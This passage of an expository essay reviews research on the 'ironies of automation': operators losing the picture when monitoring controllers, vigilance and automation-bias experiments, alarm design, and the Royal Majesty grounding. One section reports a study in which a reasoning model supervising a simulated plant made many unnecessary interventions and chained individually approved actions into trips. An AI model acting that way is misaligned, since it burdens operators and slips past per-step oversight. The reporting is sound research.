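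| 6 hours 3 minutes | 36 | | The alarm has sounded, the level is at 30% and the valve can open no further |

For five hours the controller matches the leak and holds the level steady. The level starts to fall only once the valve is fully open. Bainbridge described this as automatic control "camouflaging" a failure, so that no trend appears until it is beyond control. The alarm sounds after about 6,600 litres have leaked, whereas with the valve left alone it would have sounded after 63 minutes and 200 litres.

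When the alarm sounds, the monitoring operator knows that the level is low, but not when the trouble began or whether the cause is a leak, a weak supply or a faulty gauge. She can no longer respond in the most obvious way, by opening the valve. If the pump starts drawing air at a level of 10%, she has about 26 minutes to find the cause, roughly as long as manual operators used to spend getting to know the plant before adjusting anything.

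Manual control does not guarantee that the operator will find the leak. The operator might blame a worn valve and keep topping up the tank, hiding the leak just as the controller did. Bainbridge noted that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be as poor as monitors at noticing it in other variables.

The monitoring operator could also have caught the leak by watching the valve position. Bainbridge thought this was too much to expect, because Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments had shown that people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. This was one of her best-supported claims. The camouflage follows from how a feedback controller works and needed no experiment, but her paper did not show how often it hides a serious fault in real plants.

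Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, cites experiments by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. Bainbridge reported a more mixed result from work by Ephrath and Young, in which overall control was better by hand when there was a single loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Someone with too much to do by hand may have no attention left for the wider picture.

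### Checking a machine that decides better

The feed-tank controller worked as designed, but the operator also has to notice when a controller is making the wrong decisions. Bainbridge saw this as a more basic difficulty and concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is also unclear why that judgement should decide when to overrule the computer.

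This was an argument, not an experimental finding, and it is too strong for some tasks. An operator who could not calculate the best valve setting can still see that a tank is overflowing. The argument is stronger when a bad decision takes hours to show or looks like a clever one. Many plants now use model predictive control, which forecasts the process and adjusts it in advance, and real-time optimization, which periodically recalculates the most profitable operating conditions. If the optimizer cuts the flow to the feed tank by 8%, the operator may not know whether it has found a saving or made an error. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* (Kluge, Nazir and Manca, 2014) says that such systems seem to relieve operators by running in the background but actually require them to understand more.

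Bainbridge thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. The company then gives up some of the advantage it bought the computer for.

### Hands-on control and simulators

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. This seems to address more of the losses than any of her other remedies, because operators practise the skill, see how the process responds and have a current picture at least until they hand control back. But they practise while the plant is healthy, and usually have to take over when a fault calls for unusual actions. Managers may also dislike risking the product for practice, and Bainbridge expected some to find the idea laughable. Yet at one automated plant she knew of, management had to be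 present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

Simulators are the alternative. A very crude one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a faithful and expensive copy. Still pictures of a control panel can train people to recognize some faults, but not those that appear as changes over time, such as the leak. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to concentrate on general strategies for solving problems. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence when the instructions ran out.

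Neither kind of practice gives the operator a picture of the plant's current state. An old way to make operators attend to current readings was to have them write a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This somewhat weakens the idea that grease pencils help a carrier's radar operators remember what they plot. Perhaps writing helps only when the writer then has to use the information.

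### Automatic shutdown

Bainbridge recommended that a plant stop itself if stopping is cheap and simple, so that nobody needs a running picture to take over. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, a running picture would not help. She thought that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and a failure would be unacceptable. Perrow reached a similar conclusion by a different argument.

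An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a chemical plant often cannot stop safely or cheaply. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that stopping a plant forfeits production and takes it through shutdown and start-up, when process accidents concentrate. For these plants, Bainbridge suggested gaining time with a few emergency actions that operators have practised until they can do them automatically. This requires designers to know every category of failure that the actions have to cover.

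### Alarms on alarms

An alarm does the monitoring that people do badly, comparing a reading with a limit and sounding when the reading crosses it. Operators can then silence the alarm, acknowledge it and, ideally, address the cause. Bainbridge considered alarms essential for rare events that someone must notice quickly, but asked who would notice when the alarm system had stopped working. She suggested "alarms on alarms" if necessary, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators.

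A second alarm still depends on someone to respond. PTQ's *Q3 2026 Issue* (2026) describes BP's Mogford report on a refinery accident during a start-up, in which one hard-wired alarm was faulty and nobody had repaired it. A second, high-level alarm worked, and someone acknowledged it, but no one acted on it.

One fault can also push many readings past their limits at once and produce an alarm flood, in which the operator has to find the important alarm among dozens. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested ways of helping with this. They analysed results from 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who handled three faults on a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group saw every alarm, and a second saw only the more important ones. Filtering made little difference in the two simpler faults, but in the third, which caused a flood, the group with filtered alarms made fewer errors.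 This result is encouraging but needs repeating, because the error rate was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups and the difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.034).

Another group also had an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and gave steps for recovery. In the two simpler faults, this group reacted and recovered much faster than people who had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. In the flood, the hardest case, the AI support brought no clear improvement in errors or outcomes. The experiment does not test Bainbridge's main worry, however, because each fault began sixty seconds after the start, too soon for anyone to lose the picture as they might during a long, quiet shift.

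### Machines that fail obviously

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a monitor can't easily see the gradual loss of performance that engineers often praise as graceful degradation. She also wanted these systems to check for unusual movement in the variables they controlled. An alarm on the feed tank's inflow, set at 110 litres a minute, would have sounded after an hour and forty minutes, more than four hours before the level alarm. But the reactor's demand presumably varies, and if it sometimes reaches 110 litres a minute, the same alarm will go off when nothing is wrong.

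Comparing flows avoids some of these false alarms. If 103 litres a minute enter the tank, 100 leave and the level is steady, three litres a minute are going somewhere else. With random errors of about one litre a minute in each meter, a discrepancy of 2.8 litres a minute would be about two standard deviations. The leak reaches that size after 28 minutes, slightly before the manual operator's first correction. The system that Alhazmi tested receives such checks, along with warnings when valves reach their limits. These are a strong remedy for camouflage if the meters are accurate, but they cannot restore the operator's skill or her knowledge of the process.

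### The final irony

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A plant with alarms all day is tiring to run and perhaps badly designed, but its operators get regular practice in controlling it and thinking about it. If operators have to take over only once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face a takeover about every five years, and many operators will change jobs before they face one.

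The company therefore has to teach through training what operators at a less reliable plant would have learned on the job. It also has good reason to think it can spend less on training, since its operators seem to have little to do. Bainbridge's "may" matters because she had no figures comparing training needs across plants. A plant that can stop itself cheaply and safely could do without the extra training. For one that cannot, the reasoning is hard to fault, unless a machine can also handle the abnormal cases.

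### Recent research on control rooms

According to Strauch, about 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by late 2016. Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, reviewed three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) again links automation in nuclear control rooms to out-of-the-loop performance and poorer situation awareness, and says that a central challenge is measuring that awareness as it changes. The agreement is impressive, but part of it is later authors repeating Bainbridge's argument. Measurements of operators losing the picture during real shifts would be more convincing.

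Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, challenges the premise that abnormal cases must go to people. He had a large reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem before answering, supervise the ordinary controllers of a simulated chemical plant. The model could change targets within limits, switch on protective functions that engineers had built, or shut the plant down, but it could not move valves directly. With the ordinary controllers alone, the plant tripped (its safety system shut it down) 15 times in 39 test episodes. It never tripped with the best-performing configurations of the model.

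A fixed table of rules, given the same information and protective functions, also prevented all 15 trips, so the model's advantage was in diagnosis. It identified the cause in all 15 cases and the rule table in only two, although a case counted as correct if any of the model's several attempts was right. Alhazmi did not compare the model with human operators, and the existing protective functions and procedures could address every emergency in the tests.

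Some of Bainbridge's problems also reappeared in the new system. On one task, the model left the product far from its required grade in all three runs when the summary it received listed the target beside the measurement, and corrected it in all three when the summary gave the difference. Someone still had to decide in advance what information to give the model, just as someone has to decide which readings should trigger an alarm. Across all the models tested, three of 156 episodes ended in a trip. In two of these, a series of the model's actions led to the trip even though each action had passed the software's checks. Even a computer can evidently miss where a series of decisions is leading if it checks them one at a time.

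The models also intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no intervention. Only one of these ended in a trip, but an operator supervising them would have to keep up with many unnecessary changes. Alhazmi expects the operator's knowledge of the particular plant to be most valuable when the plant stops behaving like the system's model of it. By then the operator would have had even less practice at handling abnormal situations than the operators Bainbridge wrote about.

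## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

Bainbridge's claim that a person monitoring automation loses track of the process is hard to test in a working plant, because serious faults are rare and no two are alike. In a laboratory, researchers can give many people the same fault at the same moment and change only the automation. But most participants are students who learned the task that day.

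### Vigilance, complacency and bias

The longer people watch for rare signals, the less likely they are to detect them. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and it happens even without automation. For example, a night guard watching camera screens might become less likely to notice an intruder as the night goes on.

Automation complacency means checking an automatic system less than its real failure rate warrants. For example, a guard whose motion detector misses one intruder in fifty is complacent if, after a quiet month, he looks at the screens only once an hour. If the detector missed one intruder in a million, checking once an hour might be sensible.

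Automation bias means following a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. A guard shows it if his detector reports a cat and he resets it, although the screen beside him shows a man. Automation bias overlaps with complacency when the machine gives no alert. A guard who never looks up because the detector has not gone off is complacent, and he is also treating the lack of an alert as proof that nobody is there.

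### Mackworth's clock

Research on vigilance began with wartime aircrew who watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. According to *Workload Transition*, a National Academies book, the crews were well trained and clearly motivated, but they missed more and more submarines as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. A pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one a second, but twelve times each half hour it jumped twice the usual distance. Servicemen watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

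The half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from this work is a little strong, since Mackworth's observers still caught nearly three jumps in four at the end. The misses alone also don't show whether the observers had become worse at telling a double jump from a single one or had begun to want more evidence before pressing the key. If they wanted more evidence, an employer could recover some of the lost detections by reducing the penalty for false alarms.

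### Constant and variable reliability

To study complacency, researchers have to give participants an automated system to rely on. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two such experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

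Each person steered a target with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four meters. In every ten-minute block, sixteen malfunctions each moved a meter's pointer away from its normal position. When the computer detected a malfunction, it lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

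The computer's reliability stayed constant for half the participants. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half of the participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

Both groups caught roughly the same share of the computer's misses at first. After the fourth block, people whose computer varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of them, while the rate stayed low among people whose computer was constant. When the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

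Whether the constant computer was good or bad made no significant difference. People who had to catch seven malfunctions in every block did no better than people who had to catch two. The variable group had to catch four and a half on average, so its advantage did not come from seeing more failures. The researchers explain the advantage with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and then keep encountering it in the same way. On this explanation, people do not settle into a fixed view of a computer whose performance keeps changing.

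The 1993 paper also distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement. When people had only the meters to watch, they detected the computer's misses very efficiently, regardless of its reliability. If fatigue from watching had caused the poor detection, removing the other tasks should not have fixed it.

It is less certain whether the constant group was complacent in the strict sense. Because a malfunction lasted ten seconds, someone who glanced at the meters every thirty seconds would catch about a third of the computer's misses. To be sure of catching them all, he would have to glance every ten seconds, or sixty times in a block. Someone who is also steering might reasonably let a few malfunctions go rather than glance sixty times to find two. With seven malfunctions, the same glances would find three and a half times as many, but the people who faced seven caught no larger a share.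 This suggests that they were not matching their checking to the real failure rate, a mismatch that the strict definition of complacency requires.

The instructions also encouraged people to neglect the meters. The experimenters told them to concentrate on steering and fuel because the computer would handle the meters, then added that the computer was not completely reliable and needed supervision. Both groups heard this, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it probably lowered the constant group's detection rate. Many employers give their staff much the same instructions.

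### Taking over from an expert system

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris studied what happens after a failure is obvious, whereas people in the flight simulation had to notice the failure. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules. Some had no automation, some received advice they could accept or reject, and at the highest level the system chose and acted by itself. The system then failed, and people had to decide alone.

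The more the system had done, the worse people tended to cope when it failed. Those with poorer situation awareness also took longer to decide. People who had worked under full automation perceived the elements of the situation about as well as those who had worked by hand, but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a program choose a route can see the options without comparing them, as they would if they had to choose. Intermediate levels of automation, which left people with some of the decision, did less damage.

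This resembles the case of the driver whose navigation device fails in a strange city, and it is direct evidence for something Bainbridge had only argued. But a later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, tested thirty people on a dynamic control task at various levels of automation and found that situation awareness tended to be better at the higher levels. Performance after a failure hardly depended on the level. The tasks in the two experiments differed, and a person with less to do by hand may have more attention left for understanding. Across the two experiments, which shared a lead researcher, more automation did not reliably worsen situation awareness.

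### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a computerized aid. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft, reported when they passed points on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

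Participants faced 100 events. On six of them the aid gave no prompt, and people who did not respond made an error of omission. On another six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and people who followed it made an error of commission. People without an aid faced the same events without prompts or misleading instructions.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
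|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about two thirds of its six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of these people followed all six, although the evidence against each one was on the same screen.

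Participants relied too heavily on the aid even though they thought, on average, that it announced only 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those who had it. This is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but in Skitka's report, people with the aid gave more correct responses in total. They gave about 11 more on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If people behaved the same way however often the aid failed, its gains and losses would balance when it was wrong on about 20% of events, compared with 12% in the experiment.

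A second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, tested ways to reduce these errors. The second person in a pair helped to monitor and did multiplication problems in the spare time. Pairs missed about as many unannounced events as people working alone, and a parallel study with pilots found that two-person crews still had the problem. On average people missed 1.85 events out of six, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, and a pair would miss about 0.6 events out of six. The student pairs missed far more than this, presumably because the aid's silence gave both people the same reason not to look, as when two carrier listeners check a setting against the same display.

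Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions brought no significant improvement, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error helped somewhat. People who heard the explanation followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 for people with ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, perhaps because those events, unlike wrong instructions, gave them no occasion to remember their training.

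### An explanation based on attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought these findings together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people divide their attention.

On their account, a person with several tasks has to neglect something, so she looks less often at a machine that seems reliable. Usually nothing goes wrong, and she comes to believe that she can safely look even less. When the machine does fail, she may not be looking, or she may look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. Her general attitude to automation, her workload and the machine's consistency all affect how fast this happens.

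The account explains why complacency disappeared when people had only the meters to watch, since no other task competed for their attention. It also explains how Skitka's students could doubt the aid and still rely on it, because attention depends on habit and workload at least as much as on stated opinion.

One result seems to conflict with this explanation. People whose computer missed seven malfunctions in every block had plenty of evidence that they should look more often. But in that experiment, unnoticed malfunctions corrected themselves after ten seconds, so people who missed one suffered no consequences for not looking and probably never found out. In a real plant, some missed failures become obvious, although many small ones do not.

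Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that both experts and novices show complacency, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. If they are right, telling operators to pay more attention will achieve little. An employer would do better to reduce the competing work, or to build checking into a task the operator has to do anyway.

### Students and professional operators

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and measured how closely each outcome followed that ranking. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if an outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no trend.

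Routine performance clearly improved with automation. The average tau was 0.51, and performance rose in 12 of the 16 experiments that measured it. Nine experiments also measured how well people did the work by hand after the automation broke down. The average tau for these was −0.34, with a decline in five experiments, an improvement in one and little or no trend in three. Situation awareness also fell, with an average tau of −0.29 across eleven experiments, but this result was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test for a decline.

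Onnasch and colleagues concluded that more automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. On the feed tank, for instance, an operator alerted to a probable leak must still work out what to do. If the system instead gives an instruction to close a particular valve, she can follow it without understanding the fault.

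Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that this applies to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments tested people who were not students. Two of these used military participants whose tasks differed slightly from their own jobs, and the other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Routine performance improved with automation only in the experiment with pilots, and it got worse in one of the others. Three of the four experiments measured situation awareness, and none found a loss.

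They also report an early result of their own. Licensed nuclear power operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator (a complete working copy of a control room) with four levels of automation for their procedures. More automation did not improve their routine performance or reduce their workload, but it had a large positive effect on their situation awareness. The level of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness after controlling for other influences.

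This is a serious problem for predicting a professional's situation awareness from the amount of automation, but it is much weaker evidence about performance when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison gives no figure for how the nuclear operators performed after the automation failed. Of the professional groups, it gives one only for the air traffic controllers, who showed no trend. Onnasch and colleagues cite the pilot experiment as an example of better routine performance and worse performance under failure, but their table includes only the routine result.

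Small experiments can also easily produce a tau of zero, because the ranking method treats two conditions as equal unless the difference between them is statistically significant. Experiments with professionals tend to be small because licensed operators are expensive and hard to recruit, so some of those with a tau of zero may have missed real effects.

The trade-off is reasonably well supported for people doing a task they have just learned. For professionals, the evidence is too limited to confirm it or rule it out, though the nuclear result gives some reason to expect a smaller loss. Experienced operators already know how the process behaves, so they may understand what the automation is doing without working the controls. If so, their advantage depends on knowledge from earlier manual work, and an experiment lasting a few hours can't show what happens when that knowledge fades. People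 in a training simulator also expect something to go wrong, as they wouldn't on an ordinary shift.

Jamieson and Skraaning make the broader objection that "more automation" may not be a single quantity. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that at first trained pilots to use a fixed scale of automation levels. The airlines dropped the scale because pilots use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in different combinations, which can't be ranked from less to more automated. If the same is true of control rooms, some experiments may disagree because they rank forms of automation that have no natural order.

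Recent work on driving has not settled the matter either. A partially automated car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine the existing studies because their results conflicted. In some, drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and in others they did not. The results also conflicted on whether supervising the car was less work than driving it.

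The formaldehyde plant experiment by Amazu and colleagues is more directly relevant to AI, but the faults occurred too early in it to test complacency. To test that, researchers would have to let the AI give good advice for a long time and then make it fail, as Parasuraman did with his computer.

### Variable reliability and adaptive automation

An organization can get some of the alertness that unreliable automation produces by inserting simulated failures into a reliable system at irregular times and telling operators afterwards whether they caught them. The meter task lacked this feedback. The method works only if operators can't tell a test from a real failure and treat both as real. Operators who see a hundred tests for each real fault may start to assume that any strange reading is another test.

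Adaptive automation is a less artificial remedy. The system moves tasks between the person and the computer as the situation changes, for example by taking over a task when the person is busy and returning it later. This approach resembles Bainbridge's proposal that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, except that the timing can depend on the workload.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested a simple version in their 1992 report. Twenty-four young adults did the steering, meter and fuel tasks by hand for ten minutes. For three of the four groups, a computer then took over one task for ten minutes before returning it. These groups repeated the cycle four times. People steered and monitored the meters better while the computer handled another task, although the benefit to monitoring faded with practice. When they took a task back, they did it about as well as before.

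This is mildly encouraging, but each group had only six people, and nobody loses much skill in ten minutes. People also supervised the computer rather poorly. It occasionally drifted or reacted slowly, and they reported noticing half of these deviations in steering, 40% in monitoring and only a quarter in fuel management, the most complex task. The experiment suggests that short spells of automation do little harm to manual control, but it did not test whether the manual spells made people better monitors afterwards, which is what an HRO would most want to know.

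### When poor monitoring outweighs the benefits of automation

Even if automation does erode monitoring, it may still make an operation safer. Suppose people do a job 10,000 times by hand and make 20 errors. They and their colleagues are paying attention, so only 10% of the errors go uncaught:

20 × 0.10 = 2 uncaught errors.

Now a machine does the same job and fails once in 10,000 operations. Its monitor has grown inattentive and misses 70% of failures, which is worse than Skitka's students did when their aid stayed silent:

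1 × 0.70 = 0.7 uncaught failures.

The monitor is now seven times as likely to miss a problem, but uncaught problems have still fallen to about a third of their earlier rate, from 2.0 to 0.7 per 10,000 operations. If the monitor had stayed attentive and missed only 10% of problems, the rate would have fallen to 0.1. The loss of attention therefore adds 0.6 uncaught problems per 10,000 operations, which is worth trying to reduce but is smaller than the overall reduction of 1.3 from automation.

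The result reverses if the machine is less reliable. If the monitor misses 70% of failures, automation and manual work are equally safe when the machine fails 2 ÷ 0.70, or about 2.9, times per 10,000 operations. Above that rate, manual work is safer, even when the machine fails far less often than people make mistakes.

The comparison also assumes that an uncaught automation failure does as much harm as an uncaught human error. With one failure per 10,000 operations, the advantage disappears if the machine's failures are more than about 2.9 times as harmful. They could well be when automation hides a problem until it is large. On the feed tank, the controller let 33 times as much liquid escape before the alarm as would have escaped if nobody had touched the valve.

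An organization may also find it hard to tell whether automating a job has gained anything. Suppose the machine actually fails 2.9 times in 10,000 operations, a rate at which automation has gained nothing. If the organization learns only of the failures its monitors catch, it will count about 0.9 per 10,000 until a failure that nobody caught does visible damage.

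## The grounding of the Royal Majesty: cross-checks that relied on one source

At about 10:25 p.m. on June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a sandbank 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers believed the ship was 17 miles farther east, in the marked shipping lanes to Boston. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

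The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). For about 33 hours, the captain and three watch officers did not notice that the ship was navigating by estimated positions, although they plotted its position every hour.

### The loose cable

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9. The crew tracked its position mainly by GPS, which was accurate to about 100 metres. The ship also carried Loran-C, an older system that used radio signals from stations on land. At about 12:30 p.m. the navigator compared the two positions and found them within about a mile of each other, which was normal so far from the US coast.

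The GPS antenna's cable lay unprotected on the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it. At 12:52 p.m. its connection began to fail, and by about 1:12 p.m. the receiver had permanently lost the satellites. It switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's current position from its last known position, speed and heading.

These estimates did not allow properly for wind and current. The NTSB calculated that the wind could have created a current of 0.32 knots, enough to carry the ship more than 10 miles off course in 33 hours. The wind on her tall superstructure also pushed her west. On average she drifted about half a mile each hour while travelling at least 14 miles forward.

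The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm, then displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR". According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), the receiver was behind a wall, about 15 feet from the console where the officers worked. The console display did not change. The officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but did not see them on this voyage, even though they read the latitude and longitude from the same small screen every hour.

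### Why the autopilot accepted the estimates

Raytheon designed the receiver and STN Atlas designed the autopilot, and the two companies made different assumptions about how a receiver would report a lost signal. During dead reckoning, the receiver still labelled its messages as GPS data but changed a marker in them from "valid" to "invalid". The autopilot did not read that marker. Its designers expected a receiver without satellites to send blanks or a position that stopped changing, and the autopilot would have alerted the crew to either. The industry standard had no agreed way to report dead reckoning.

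The ship's owner, Majesty Cruise Line, had set the receiver to use dead reckoning as a backup. In tests after the accident, a receiver with no satellite signal and no speed or heading data kept sending its last position, and that repeated position would have set off the autopilot's alarm. The backup therefore hid the failure, much as the controller hid the leak in the feed tank.

### How the checks lost their independence

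The autopilot checked the receiver by making its own dead-reckoning estimate. If the two positions differed by more than 200 metres, a loud alarm sounded. But both devices took their speed and heading from the same instruments. If *E* is the estimated position and *D* is the drift, the ship was really at *E* + *D*, while the alarm compared

*E* − *E* = 0.

The result was zero no matter how large *D* became. Even with working satellites, the autopilot restarted its estimate from each position it accepted, so the alarm was better at catching sudden jumps than slow drift.

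A second alarm compared the receiver's position with the planned route. It did not sound because the autopilot was steering to keep that same position on the route. The electronic map on the radar screen also used the receiver's position.

The officers' checks had the same weakness. Company rules required them to check the position at least every half hour, and the master wanted an hourly plot on the paper chart. They copied the plots from the GPS receiver, so the marks followed the route and agreed with the map. When the master visited the bridge, he looked at both and found that they matched. The officers and the master were like carrier listeners who all read the same display, so agreement among so many people was weaker evidence than it seemed.

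Loran-C could have exposed the error on the first evening. If the drift was steady, the error reached three miles after about six hours, more than twenty-seven hours before the grounding. An officer who checked Loran-C then would have found a gap of at least two miles, even if Loran-C was off by a mile.

Another clue was available from an automatic logger on the bridge, which took its course and speed from the GPS receiver. After the signal failed, the logger kept recording courses of 197° and 0° in turn, while the ship was steering about 336°.

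### The last six hours

The distances off course in this table are estimates, mostly from Asaf Degani's chapter *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*.

| Time on June 10 | Miles off course | What the officers saw or heard | What they concluded or did | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 and 6:00 p.m. | 14 to 14.5 | GPS positions on the planned route | The ship was on course | Loran-C, which should have differed by about 14 miles |
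| 6:45 to 7:20 p.m. | 15 | A radar target where they expected BA, the first buoy of the Boston lanes | It was BA | Loran-C, or identifying the buoy by eye |
| From about 8:30 p.m. | 15 to 16 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing more | The chart, Loran-C, or a longer radar range |
| 9:45 to 10:10 p.m. | 16 | No sign of BB, the second buoy | The second officer trusted the GPS and told the master he had seen BB | Loran-C, or radar on its 12-mile range, which would have shown Nantucket |
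| Soon after 10:10 p.m. | Nearly 17 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing more | The echo sounder, which measures depth |

The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 5:00 and 6:00 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's real position, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the systems.

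His mistake about the buoy is easier to understand. The target was probably the AR buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles from BA. Degani points out that the ship was by then about 15 miles off course, so AR appeared on the radar almost exactly where the map showed BA. The radar was independent of the GPS, so this was a real check, though it happened to give the wrong result. But it relied on a single target, and buoys look much alike on radar. Glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from identifying the buoy by eye. He told the master that the ship had passed BA but did not mention that he hadn't identified the buoy visually, and the master did not ask.

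The second officer took over at 8:00 p.m. and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. The lookouts reported red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket that ships in the Boston lanes cannot normally see. They also reported a flashing red light, and the officer could have seen on the chart that the nearest such light marked the shoal where the ship grounded.

When the master asked about the BB buoy, the second officer twice said he had seen it, but he later admitted he had not. He had answered yes because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and he thought the radar might have missed the buoy. His answer sounded to the master like an independent sighting, but it was based only on the GPS position.

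At 8:42 p.m. two fishing crews, who could see that the ship was in the wrong place, began radioing it. They gave a position about 17 miles from where the second officer thought the ship was. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not respond, partly because the calls conveyed no urgency. Because he was wrong about the ship's position, he also had a reason to assume that the calls were meant for another ship.

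At about 10:20 p.m. the ship veered suddenly. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The ship grounded before the helmsman could carry out the master's order to turn.

### Design, individual practice and company procedure

Giving each cause a percentage makes little sense, because any one of several changes could have prevented the grounding. The design failures came first. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer never connected it. With that alarm, the officers would have learned of the fault shortly after leaving Bermuda. The autopilot received both GPS and Loran-C positions but could use only one at a time and could not compare them.

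What individual officers did mattered most near land. The second officer could have checked Loran-C, increased the radar's range or called the master. The depth alarm was also still set to zero, the setting for use in port. At its usual setting of three metres of water under the keel, it might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

The company had no rules specifying how to check a position or requiring officers to compare GPS with Loran-C. STN Atlas offered formal training, but the company did not buy it. The second officer had joined on May 1 and learned the system in three weeks on the job, with no test at the end. However, under the company's bridge guide, officers did have to identify navigation marks positively and call the master if an expected mark failed to appear. The second officer did not call the master when this happened.

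I think design and company procedure mostly explain why the fault went unnoticed for the first thirty hours, because every officer missed it. After 8:30 p.m., the second officer's own decisions matter much more.

### Complacency or reasonable trust?

Popular accounts often blame the crew. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* lists "navigational complacency" among the causes, along with fatigue, which the NTSB ruled out. Lützhöft and Dekker instead reconstruct the accident from the crew's point of view in *On Your Watch* (2002). They argue that automation changes the work it is meant to support, creating new ways to make mistakes and delaying the chance to catch them.

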